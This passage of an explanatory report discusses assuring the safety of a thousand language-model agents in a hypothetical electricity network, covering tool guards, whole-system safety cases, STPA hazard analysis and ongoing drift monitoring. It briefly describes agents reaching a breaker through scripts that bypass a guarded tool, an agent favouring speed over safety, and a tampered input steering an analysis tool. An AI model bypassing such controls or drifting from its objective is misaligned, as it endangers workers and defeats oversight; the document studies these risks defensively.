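A rule on a tool restricts only what agents do through that tool. If the switching agent can also reach the breaker through a maintenance login or a script it writes, the rule on the switching tool offers little protection. The company has to make the guarded tool the only way to reach the breaker, for example by giving the breaker's password to the guard program but not to any agent.

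Richard and colleagues are cautious about how much companies can already claim for such rules. They list executable runtime constraints among a few narrow claims that evidence could support if the methods mature.

### What a guard is worth to the network company

The 1,000 agents in the invented network company take about 730 harmful actions a year. Suppose that 1% of these are unsafe switching requests. The guard then faces

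730 × 0.01 = 7.3

unsafe requests a year. If it fails on one in 1,000 of them, the expected number that get through is 0.0073 a year, or one in about 137 years. With ten times as many agents it is one in about 14 years, although the guard is no worse than before. Over 30 years of operation, the chance of at least one unsafe switching rises from about 20% to about 89%.

One failure in 1,000 is a modest target, a rate that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with "weak" assurance. A very simple guard might do much better. At one failure in a million, the average gap between failures would be about 137,000 years.

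Such figures assume that the guard's failures are independent of the agents' mistakes. Suppose instead that 1% of the unsafe requests come from a false record that the guard also reads. The guard will approve all of those, so one will get through about every 14 years even if the guard is otherwise perfect. At 10%, one will get through about every 16 months. The company would gain more by giving the guard its own source of information than by perfecting its code.

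The calculation also treats each request as a fresh chance of failure. This suits a programming error that only certain unusual requests trigger, but a relay that breaks will stay broken until somebody repairs it. Suppose that a relay in the guard fails once in 500 years on average and that engineers test it once a year. A failure then goes unnoticed for about six months, so the chance that the relay is broken at any given moment is

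0.5/500 = 1/1,000.

If unsafe requests are very rare, the yearly test will probably find the broken relay before the next one arrives. The probability of failure on demand is then a sensible measure because it accounts for the testing. With 73 unsafe requests a year, the next one arrives about five days after the relay breaks, almost certainly before the test. Nearly every relay failure then leads to an accident, so the first accident comes after roughly 500 years on average, even if requests become more frequent. The 14-year average would apply only if the company left the relay unrepaired after the first accident and let dozens more follow.

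This is why IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, uses two measures. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the 2010 edition uses the probability of failure on demand. For one that has to act more often, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The network company's guard faces 7.3 unsafe requests a year, so the hourly measure applies. One failure in 500 years is about 2.3 failures in ten million hours.

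Wrong refusals matter too. If the company restores current after 300 jobs a day and the guard wrongly refuses 1% of the requests, it will make about 1,095 wrong refusals a year and 7.3 correct ones. Controllers who find that 150 out of 151 refusals are mistakes may start to override them out of habit. A guard that reads a key switch should rarely refuse wrongly, but one that estimates danger from many uncertain signs could easily do so.

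### Official guidance

Government agencies take a similar position on language models in control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may be unreliable and may invent plausible but false information.

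In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with stated thresholds for switching. They also prefer that the control network send data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the network.

This advice relies more on human operators than Bloomfield and Rushby do, since they doubt that people supervise automation well. It also guards only partly against indirect harm. The agencies describe language models as typical of business networks, which are at some distance from the machinery, and the company would probably run its records agent on such a network. A false entry there can still lead to current on the wrong line. The agencies recognise that false information can lead people to create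 unsafe conditions, and suggest that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings.

### Work without a simple safe state

Cutting power to a line protects the repair crew, but it may kill a hospital patient if the hospital's generators have failed. Much organisational work has no obvious safe default. During a storm with hundreds of faults, an agent that decides which to repair first can't just stop, because every delay leaves somebody without power. A guard that checks proposed actions also won't catch an alarm that an agent ranked too low, because no agent has proposed an action for it to check.

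A company can sometimes redesign the work so that a safe state exists. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of a shared road, so that it no longer needs sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings. The network company could build another supply to the hospital, so that leaving one line without power would be tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a simple detector that selects the right one.

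Simple safeguards can also address some omissions. A timer could send any alarm from the hospital's supply to a human controller if it went unanswered for five minutes, however the agents had ranked it. But a timer cannot determine whether the controller then repaired the right fault first.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards alone are unlikely to protect an AI system fully in a complex environment. For decisions such as what to repair in a storm, they rely instead on a mix of different checks, human review and preparation for recovery, which they expect to give only modest confidence. Their strongest claims therefore hold for opening and closing breakers but not for these decisions.

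### False information

A guard can fail even when its rule is correct if the information it receives is wrong. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to other object to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output would have had the same wrong information about where she was going.

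One remedy is to give the guard its own simple sensors, as the key circuit does for the network company. Bloomfield and Rushby favour separate sensing but warn that nobody can prove that two sources fail independently. Some situations are hard for every sensor. A crew leader may also forget to take the key, and the circuit will then allow the breaker to close.

Some safeguards must rely on records because sensors can't detect the facts they need. For example, a hospital's guard can block a drug to which a patient is allergic only if the allergy is in the patient's file. If the hospital lets only clinicians change the allergy field, an agent that misreads a doctor's letter can't alter the data the guard uses. Clinicians may still make mistakes, but that risk existed before the hospital had agents.

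### Permitted actions that combine into harm

A rule that checked one booking at a time would have approved each of the two outages that left the hospital on its generators. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents as examples of unexpected interactions like this one. They expect AI to make such interactions more likely, because systems that use language become involved in more of an organisation's work than anyone planned.

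The company can respond with rules about the state of the whole network. Before it approves a booking, the guard can count the lines that will still supply the hospital and require at least one. A cruder limit, such as no more than ten lines out of service at any time, would also stop some combinations that nobody had thought of, though it would delay some harmless work.

Somebody still has to choose the right conditions, and experience in aviation suggests that the greatest danger is in choosing the wrong ones. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They report that investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not account for a single faulty sensor. The network company could likewise build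 a guard that always enforces its rule and still lose a crew to a hazard the rule doesn't cover.

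## The case for a safety argument covering the whole system before use

The guard on line 14 controls the breaker, but current can reach a line in other ways. Suppose the hospital at the far end has switched to its emergency generators, and a faulty changeover switch connects them to the line. Line 14 is then live even though the breaker is open, the key is out and the guard is working correctly. Supporters of the second view want the company to look for such hazards before any agent starts work, by making one safety case that covers the agents, people, procedures and equipment together.

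### Why separate cases are not enough

Aviation already works roughly this way. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It examines software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because a program that is harmless in one setting may be deadly in another. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that engineers often draw the boundary of a complex system too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, and leave out the people who use it.

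A mathematical result also supports examining the whole system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe when they exchange messages, though it doesn't show how common such pairs are. A group's safety therefore can't be inferred from its members' safety alone, but the group can be analysed directly as one bigger agent, which is no different in principle from analysing a single agent.

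In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two apparently safe models together got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This figure can't be applied to the network company's agents because they aren't trying to defeat its safeguards.

Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, raised the problem for safety engineers before most companies had language-model agents. They expected software agents to take over roles that human users had filled, and asked how to assure the safety of several agents interacting. They discuss single-point failures, where one fault is enough to defeat the system, and common-cause failures. In the network company, two checks depend on the maintenance record,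 so it could be a single point of failure, and a language model that many agents share could be a common cause. Both would be easy to miss in a safety case that covered only one agent.

### Part of a safety case for line 14

The main claim is that no line carries current while anyone is working on it, as long as the company stays within its *operating envelope*, the declared set of tasks, conditions and permissions for which it claims the system is safe. The envelope might allow up to 40 open faults and winds of up to 80 kilometres an hour, and limit the agents to a fixed list of tools. People take over the switching whenever the system is outside the envelope.

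Four smaller claims support the main one:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The breaker can't close while a key for the line is out. | Analysis of the circuit; yearly tests of every key box |
| 2. Nobody works on a line without taking a key, and the key goes back only when everyone is clear. | Training records; unannounced visits to 400 jobs |
| 3. Current from any other source can't harm the crew. | Network diagrams; inspections of the earths on both sides of the work |
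| 4. Nobody bypasses the key circuit because of something an agent wrote. | A list of people who can override the circuit; exercises in which they receive false records |

The argument connects these claims. A line becomes live only if its breaker closes or current arrives from elsewhere. Claims 1 and 2 rule out the breaker closing during work unless somebody bypasses the circuit, and claim 4 rules out the bypasses that agents might cause. Claim 3 covers current from elsewhere, including the hospital's generators. The argument has a gap, because a controller might bypass the circuit for a reason unrelated to agents. The company would have to widen claim 4 or add another claim. Writing the argument out makes such gaps easier to find.

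Engineers could have established claims 1 and 3 before the company had any agents. Claim 2 depends on the crews' discipline, which agents can undermine. Suppose the scheduling agent texts each crew leader when a line is dead. The texts are always right, so after some months a few crew leaders stop driving to the substation to fetch the key. Those crews have lost their protection, even though the guard still works. If inspectors made their 400 visits before the agents arrived, their evidence no longer reflects how the crews work.

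The strongest reason for a joint safety case is that the team that verifies the key circuit has no reason to read the scheduling agent's texts, and the team that tests the agent sees only that its texts are correct.

### Searching for hazards with STPA

The claims about other sources of current and about overrides are in the table only because somebody thought of them. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for the problems behind such claims. With older methods, analysts usually divide a system into components, consider how each might fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that this approach overlooks accidents in which every component does what its designers intended.

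One example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and nobody could drive the rental cars off. Although no part of any car had failed, the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) places two things inside the controller, a process model, which is its beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs to select an action. A sound algorithm can still select a disastrous action if the beliefs are false. Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander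 this way. When its legs unfolded, the sensors falsely signalled touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

The switching agent's mistake on line 14 has the same form. Its algorithm was to restore current to lines where work was complete, and it mistook line 14 for one of them. An STPA of this agent would have four steps.

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a crew member or a hospital patient. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as "a line carries current while someone is working on it". They leave possible causes, such as a misread message, until later, because analysts who start from the causes they already know tend to miss others. They then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "no line may carry current while someone is working on it".

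The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the work and what feedback they get. For line 14 it can take the form of a table:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shift controller (a person) | Approves or stops switching plans; can override the key circuit | Plans from the switching agent; alarms; telephone calls |
| Scheduling agent | Assigns jobs; releases lines for service | Maintenance record |
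| Switching agent | Opens and closes breakers through the guard | Breaker positions; maintenance record; schedule |
| Crew leader | Starts and stops work; takes and returns the key | The site itself; texts from the scheduling agent |

The table shows a problem with the switching agent, which can send current towards a crew but receives information from the crew only through records that another agent writes.

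In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, which for the switching agent might look like this:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example on line 14 |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The hospital's generators fail, and the agent leaves the line dead although nobody is working on it |
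| The controller gives an unsafe command | The agent closes the breaker while a crew is at tower 7 |
| The command comes too early or too late | The agent closes the breaker after the crew has left but before anyone has removed the earths, causing a short circuit |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent ends a planned outage at three o'clock although the work has overrun |

The guard can't help in the first row, because there is no command for it to refuse.

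The fourth step is to find out why each unsafe action might occur. For the crew at tower 7, the analysts would trace the false belief back through the schedule and the maintenance record to the message "6 finished, heading to 7". They would also consider correct commands that have no effect. For example, a breaker might stick when the agent orders it to open, while the record still shows the line as dead.

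These causes lead to more specific constraints. The company could require at least one site report that has not passed through the records agent before anyone releases a line. It could forbid the scheduling agent to write "confirmed" without naming the person who confirmed the work. It could also require crews to test for voltage whatever the record shows.

Software can enforce some of these constraints. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining STPA with information flow control, which labels data and restricts how a program may use it according to its label. The network company could label every entry with its source. The switching tool would then reject the "double check" on line 14, because both entries would carry the records agent's label.

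Constraints may also need revision when the agents improve. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, includes the constraint that safeguards must always match the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. For example, if the company gives the switching agent a model that writes better scripts, it should check again that the guarded tool is the agent's only route to the breaker.

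Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every cause that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so they are not neutral. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is favourable to STPA but identifies its cost as the main obstacle to its use. The paper describes a tool in which a language model helps with the analysis, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it finds include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed while validation errors remain. A company with 1,000 agents will be tempted to have some of them write its hazard analysis, and it would then need to assure those agents too.

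The number of agents is another difficulty. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, far too many to study one by one. If the agents fall into 12 roles, assessors can instead study the 78 possible pairs of roles, including each role paired with itself. This works only if agents in the same role behave alike and don't form new connections as they work.

### What agents do to the argument

Richard and colleagues examined how much of established testing depends on conditions like these. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO military sources, and extracted 240 practices for testing and evaluating AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test and arrived at eight assumptions. They argue that agents weaken all eight. The examples in the table apply these assumptions to the network company.

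| Assumption | How it might fail in the network company |
|---|---|
| A few tests can represent each class of behaviour | Two schedule changes look alike, but one sends a crew to a line that is about to go live |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The switching agent decides for itself which records to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are known before use | A contractor's agent begins to answer scheduling messages |
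| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | One unusual step early in a plan changes all the later ones |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | "Complete" gradually acquires a new meaning |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent under pressure starts to favour fast restoration over safe restoration |
| A component behaves in the group as it did in its own tests | The switching agent reads text from other agents that testers never wrote |
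| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Plans arrive faster than the shift controller can read them |

All eight are premises of the argument from test results to a claim about the system in use, so Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in that argument. For example, if the switching agent has changed since engineers tested it, their results are still accurate but no longer support the claim, and more results of the same kind won't help. The company may meet every testing requirement in its contract and still have little reason to trust the agent.

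The company can repair such an argument in two ways. It can make the assumption true, for example by letting the switching agent read only forms with fixed fields, so that testers know what its inputs will look like. Or it can narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applies a strict version of the second approach, in which evidence from one deployment never counts towards a claim about another. Under that rule, a supplier's good results at a different electricity network would not support the company's claim, although they might help it decide what to test.

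Richard and colleagues identified the eight assumptions through analysis and did no experiments to measure how badly agents violate them. They also relied on public documents, so military testers may have better, unpublished methods. But Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Beyond Component Testing*. They list five mismatches between classical testing and agents, one of which is that failures often arise from the way planners, memory, tools, users and other agents work together. Of the 262 papers they classified, 105 were mainly about evaluating behaviour, and only 14 were about whether results stay valid over time.

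### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record doesn't support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour. They propose ten narrower claims that a safety case could support if methods improve.

Three of the claims in the safety argument concern what the system may do. The first is that the agent works within declared limits. The second is that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final result looks acceptable. The third is that the most consequential actions are checked against rules before they take effect.

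The idea of an envelope comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is designed to operate. Testers can then sample scenarios from the declared range and report how much of it they have covered. Richard and colleagues doubt that this will transfer easily to war, where an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody declared. An electricity network is an easier case, because the company can measure wind speeds and count faults. But a storm could push the network outside the envelope within an hour, when the company most needs its agents. The safety case therefore has to show that people can take over the work of 1,000 agents then, or that the work can safely wait.

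Three more claims concern change. The first is that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. The second is that they can trace the change to a cause and judge whether it was justified. The third is that corrections reach every part of the system that relied on the old information. On line 14, correcting the maintenance record would not be enough if the schedule still listed the line as available.

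The last four claims are about groups of agents. The first is that the company has tested the assembled group, can measure how its results differ from those expected from individual tests, and can trace any difference to a design choice. Suppose the separate tests lead engineers to expect two wrong releases per 1,000 jobs, but the assembled system makes nine. The engineers can run the same jobs with a structured form in place of free text, or with an orchestrator in place of direct handoffs, to see which change lowers the number. They must also repeat each run, because if the original design makes anywhere from five to 13 wrong releases, a fall from nine to seven could be chance. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that for seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

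The claim about interfaces is that testers can observe the handoffs and know how agents respond to them. Engineers specify the interfaces of ordinary software in advance, but when agents exchange free text, each message is new, so testers have to map the interface by experiment. They can alter messages in many small ways and record what the next agent does. For example, they might test which of "6 finished, heading to 7", "6 done, on to 7" and "finished 6, 7 next" cause the records agent to close the job. Richard and colleagues include a person's first instruction among these interfaces, since an agent has to interpret that too.

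To support the claim about propagation, the company has to be able to trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread. Engineers can insert a false "complete" into a simulated record and watch how far it travels. They could choose which other faults to insert from the 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues identified, and use an STPA control structure to decide where to insert them. The false entry for line 14 had the right form but was wrong, and Richard and colleagues warn that a separate validating agent at each handoff will miss such content, though it might stop some other errors.

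The claim about emergence is the hardest of the four to support. The company must show that it can detect and describe abilities or goals that appear only in the group. Some of these will be useful, since companies often combine agents hoping they will solve problems together. Researchers have proposed tracking signs of instability, such as changes in how agents use tools or coordinate, but nobody has established how much change should cause alarm. A company could support the other three claims reasonably well today and still have little evidence for this one.

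Formal proof can replace testing for only some of this work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no study offers a general way to verify arbitrary arrangements of agents, even when each part has been verified. Checking the rules for how agents exchange messages is more practical. Engineers might prove that no sequence of handoffs can give the scheduling agent permission to operate a breaker, but the proof wouldn't show whether "complete" means the crew has left.

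The ten claims do not include one that people can supervise the agents effectively. Richard and colleagues left this out because it requires studies of human operators, which their collection of testing practices didn't include. The omission is serious for the network company, whose safety case depends on controllers not overriding the key circuit when an agent gives them false information.

They also endorse reopening the case for the whole system whenever the company adds an agent or changes how agents work together, because testing the new agent alone is not enough. This could take a lot of work. If each of the 12 roles gets one significant change a month, the company will reopen its case 144 times a year. It could reduce the work by deciding in advance which changes affect which claims. For example, a new model for the agent that drafts customer letters may not affect the case for line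 14 if no other agent uses those letters.

### What current standards require

Several standards already require parts of such a case. Under IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, companies must analyse hazards, decide how reliable each safety function must be, and show that the equipment is that reliable. This suits the key circuit well. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, goes further and requires a safety case for the product.

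The University of York has published two complementary guides, AMLAS and SACE. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* notes that AMLAS applies the safety case to components that use machine learning. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and its operating environment. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them.

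None of these documents was written for hundreds of language-model agents that change one another's behaviour through free text. A company can use them to build a case for a guard, a learned component or a single autonomous machine, but it has to work out for itself how to argue from the safety of each agent to the safety of the group. Reid and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no established standards for governing multi-agent systems based on language models. Until there are, two companies could both claim to have a whole-system safety case and mean very different things.

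### The Nimrod and paper safety

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and explain away the rest. A long document full of claims and test results can then increase confidence in the system without making it safer.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In his official review of 2009, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes in *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

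The review traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the work then became a paperwork exercise. The people involved missed the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

The network company could easily make the same mistake. After a year in which the agents have hurt nobody, a manager who asks for a safety case may expect it to confirm the shared belief that they are safe. The company also has a temptation that the Nimrod's engineers did not, which is to have a language model write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon.

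Haddon-Cave proposed improving safety cases rather than giving them up. In his review, he proposed that they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", as Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. This is good advice, but a company can't rely on everybody having the right attitude.

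Bloomfield and Rushby offer a more structured reply called Assurance 2.0. People making the case must look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. They record each doubt in the case next to the claim it challenges, along with how they dealt with it. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which no remaining doubt could credibly overturn the decision.

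One doubt about claim 2 in the line 14 case is that crew leaders may skip the key because the scheduling agent's texts have always been right. Inspectors made their 400 visits before the agents arrived, so those visits can't resolve this doubt. The company might change the texts so that they tell crews to collect a key but don't mention whether the line is dead, and then repeat the visits during a trial. A reviewer could follow both the doubt and the company's response, and object if the trial was too short.

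The method makes bias easier to see but can't remove it. People who are sure that the agents are safe may record only the doubts they can answer. The Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent a bad safety case, so it matters whether reviewers have the time and authority to reject one. A company could pay a separate team to find doubts and judge the team by how many serious ones it finds. The team could start with STPA, since each unsafe control action is a reason the main claim could be false.

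Some doubts will remain however hard the team works, such as whether the records agent and the switching agent will still interpret "complete" the same way six months after they start work. No test before then can settle this, so the company must either keep the agents out of switching or approve them and set a date by which somebody has to check.

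## The case for gathering safety evidence throughout operation

Supporters of the third view regard the doubt about "complete" as normal for agents. Approval before use can show that the network company's agents were acceptably safe when engineers tested them, but the company needs new evidence for as long as the agents run. Richard and colleagues therefore call the decision to put such a system into service "a continuing act".

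### Agents that change under the same version number

Engineers usually keep evidence current by freezing a system, recording its version and testing again after any declared change. But an agent's behaviour can change without any declared change to the system. Richard and colleagues imagine a naval system that maintains a picture of nearby ships and hands it to each new officer of the watch. The system passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. The inferences influence its later behaviour, but the software stays the same, so nobody has a reason to test it again. Freezing the memory would preserve the system as tested, but it would also remove the ability the navy wanted it for.

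Memory can also affect choices that seem unrelated to it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of a user's private life. In one example, the user liked to skim novels and the task was to merge a large product catalogue, which calls for a "comprehensive" check instead of a "quick" one. With such memories, the models worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

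These are worst cases, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce the strongest effect. When they swapped memories between scenarios so that the memory and the task shared no wording, one model still showed 85% of the original effect and another showed 41%. In the network company, a stored remark that a shift controller hates waiting might lead the switching agent to shorten a safety check.

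Changes also come from outside the company. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) collects 107 real changes to software that agents' stored skills rely on. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in all eight runs of GPT-4o in May 2026 but in none of eight in June, although the procedure and dated model name were the same. The paper infers that the provider had silently updated the model, though this is a single case.

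Agents change one another's behaviour too. If the records agent starts to write shorter notes, the scheduling agent has less information to work with, even though nobody has modified the scheduling agent.

### A baseline and a record of origins

A behavioural baseline describes how an agent behaves while the company considers its behaviour acceptable. Engineers run the agent many times on the same tasks, with its model, instructions, tools and starting memory fixed, and measure how much the results vary. They need separate baselines for calm days and storms, because behaviour that is normal in one may be a warning sign in the other.

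A few runs are not enough to tell whether a model's behaviour has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the provider may be the cause, but with so few attempts, ordinary variation could also explain the failure.

Suppose the engineers give the records agent 200 ambiguous crew messages, and it asks for clarification on 30 of them (15%). They also record which tools it uses and in what order. *AgentAssay* (2026) turns each run into a set of such numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, and tests whether the average has changed by more than variation between runs would explain.

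Once the agents are in service, the company records their trajectories and the origin of everything they store. The record for line 14 would show that the records agent entered "complete" at ten past two because of the message "6 finished, heading to 7". Without such a record, as *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out, a company can show that a fact is in the store but not how it got there. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes also recording which agents verified a claim and which only reused it. For line 14, this would show that two agents had relied on "complete" and that no agent had verified it.

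Someone has to record this information when an agent creates the entry, but Richard and colleagues find that developers rarely do. If the scheduling agent read ten entries before releasing line 14, even a good log will list all ten, though the release may have depended on only one. *MemShift* (2026) therefore treats a log of reads as only an approximation of what a stored item depends on.

### Departures from the baseline

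Three months later, the engineers give the records agent the same 200 messages, and it asks for clarification on only 16 (8%). If nothing had changed, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 35. The gap is worth investigating, but a company that makes 100 such comparisons should expect about three gaps this large even if no agent has changed.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system. It counts how often they choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, refusing, authorising an action or passing the request to a person:

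D = requests with different outcomes / all requests.

If the versions differ on 15 of 500 saved requests, D is 0.03. Some of the 15 may be improvements, so engineers have to inspect them. They should also compare two runs of the old version to see how much of the difference is ordinary variation. The measure misses changes in content. If a records agent now writes "complete" where it used to write "open", D doesn't count the change, because the agent updated the record both times.

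Slow drift is harder to detect. Some monitors keep adjusting their baseline to recent behaviour, and Richard and colleagues warn that this baseline can absorb gradual degradation. If the records agent's rate of asking falls by half a percentage point a week, no single week looks unusual, but after 20 weeks the rate has dropped from 15% to 5%.

One remedy is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the model, configuration and starting memory that engineers originally approved. The company regularly gives the twin a sample of live requests and compares its behaviour with that of the working agent. This helps only if the company can freeze the model. If a provider changes the model behind both copies without notice, their behaviour may change in the same way and the comparison may miss it. A difference also doesn't show which copy is right, because the working agent may differ only in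 having learned to use a new form that the twin has never encountered.

### Finding the cause

An agent may change its priorities because it has new information or because it has misunderstood its goal, and Richard and colleagues note that the two can look identical from outside. Engineers therefore need to know why behaviour changed before they decide what to do. Trajectories show which memories, tools and messages the agent used, but engineers need an experiment to find out which of them caused the change.

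*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records a run at the points where it could have gone differently, such as a model's reply or a tool's result. Engineers can then replay the recorded results at some of these points and run new code at the others. For line 14, they could replay the crew leader's message and the records agent's mistaken reply, then run a new handoff check live to see whether it stops the mistake.

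Chawla and Koul tested this with deliberately damaged versions of the code that guards tools. Their partial replays caught every version that let the recorded unsafe action through, whereas a test that took every result from the recording caught none. However, a replay reproduces only one recorded run, and the live system may have changed since.

Engineers can test the influence of memory by removing parts of it and repeating the task. If the records agent starts asking for clarification again when they hide the last three months of entries, those entries probably caused it to stop asking.

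### Correcting every copy

Suppose a clerk notices the false entry for line 14 and changes "complete" back to "open". The schedule still contains the note "work confirmed complete", an evening summary still lists the line as available, and the switching agent is still working from text that includes the old status. Any of these copies can reintroduce the error. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) makes the same point about database recovery, which restores the stored rows but doesn't remove a false belief from a model's working text.

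The copies may even look like evidence against the correction. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examines three ways of deciding what may enter shared memory, based on whether sources agree, whether entries are consistent and how much authority a source has. Each let some falsehoods through. A second source could help a claim get in even when that source was a perfect copy of the first.

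Agents sometimes correct such errors themselves. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), 54.6% of the steps from one agent to the next corrected or weakened a false claim, and 7.3% made one worse, although agents also removed or distorted some true claims. But in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that had received misinformation and started with a wrong answer ended with the right one in only 10% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the group. Self-correction therefore helps, but it is too unreliable to protect a repair crew.

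A more dependable method is to follow the recorded links from a false entry to everything that agents built on it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that does this. When somebody withdraws an entry, the system also withdraws the conclusions that depend on it, and it quarantines summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from sound sources. It marks reversible actions for compensation but can only log irreversible ones, so it also blocks irreversible actions while certain entries await approval. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of the protocol and found no violation of its rules, but the repair can follow only recorded links.

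*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose response depends on the risk. It may let an agent use a doubtful summary to answer a routine question, but it blocks a high-risk action that relies on the same summary. On 2,700 synthetic tasks, the system succeeded 95% of the time but chose exactly the right response only 73% of the time, because a cautious refusal could also count as a success.

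*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) compares this kind of dependency-guided repair with asking a language model what to fix. Following dependencies recovered 85.3% of cases, leaving about one in seven unrepaired, while asking a language model recovered 77.3%. The two methods performed about equally when both used a Gemini model.

Records can be repaired without deleting outdated entries. *PACMI* (2026) keeps these entries as history but marks them as unfit for current decisions. The network company would want this because anyone investigating a near miss on line 14 needs to see that the record once read "complete".

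A correction can be wrong. In one case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol had moved a set of files correctly, but it had inherited notes that falsely described past mistakes in such work. The agent checked the move and confirmed that it was right, then redirected the files' placeholders to outdated copies anyway. The company should ask where a correction came from, as it does for any other entry.

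*Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that a deletion must reach every derived copy held by every agent that read the original, and finds that research on shared memory rarely tests this. The company can search its own agents' memories, but it can only ask a contractor to correct a copy held by the contractor's agent.

### Staged release

Correcting an agent or changing its model can make its old baseline inaccurate. When a provider changes a model, *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the company to suspend the agent, discard its baseline, build a new one, and reinstate the agent only if it passes. If all 1,000 agents share a model, this rule suspends them all at once, so the company needs people who can take over or continued access to the old model. An unannounced update wouldn't trigger the rule, but running a short set of fixed tests every morning could help detect it.

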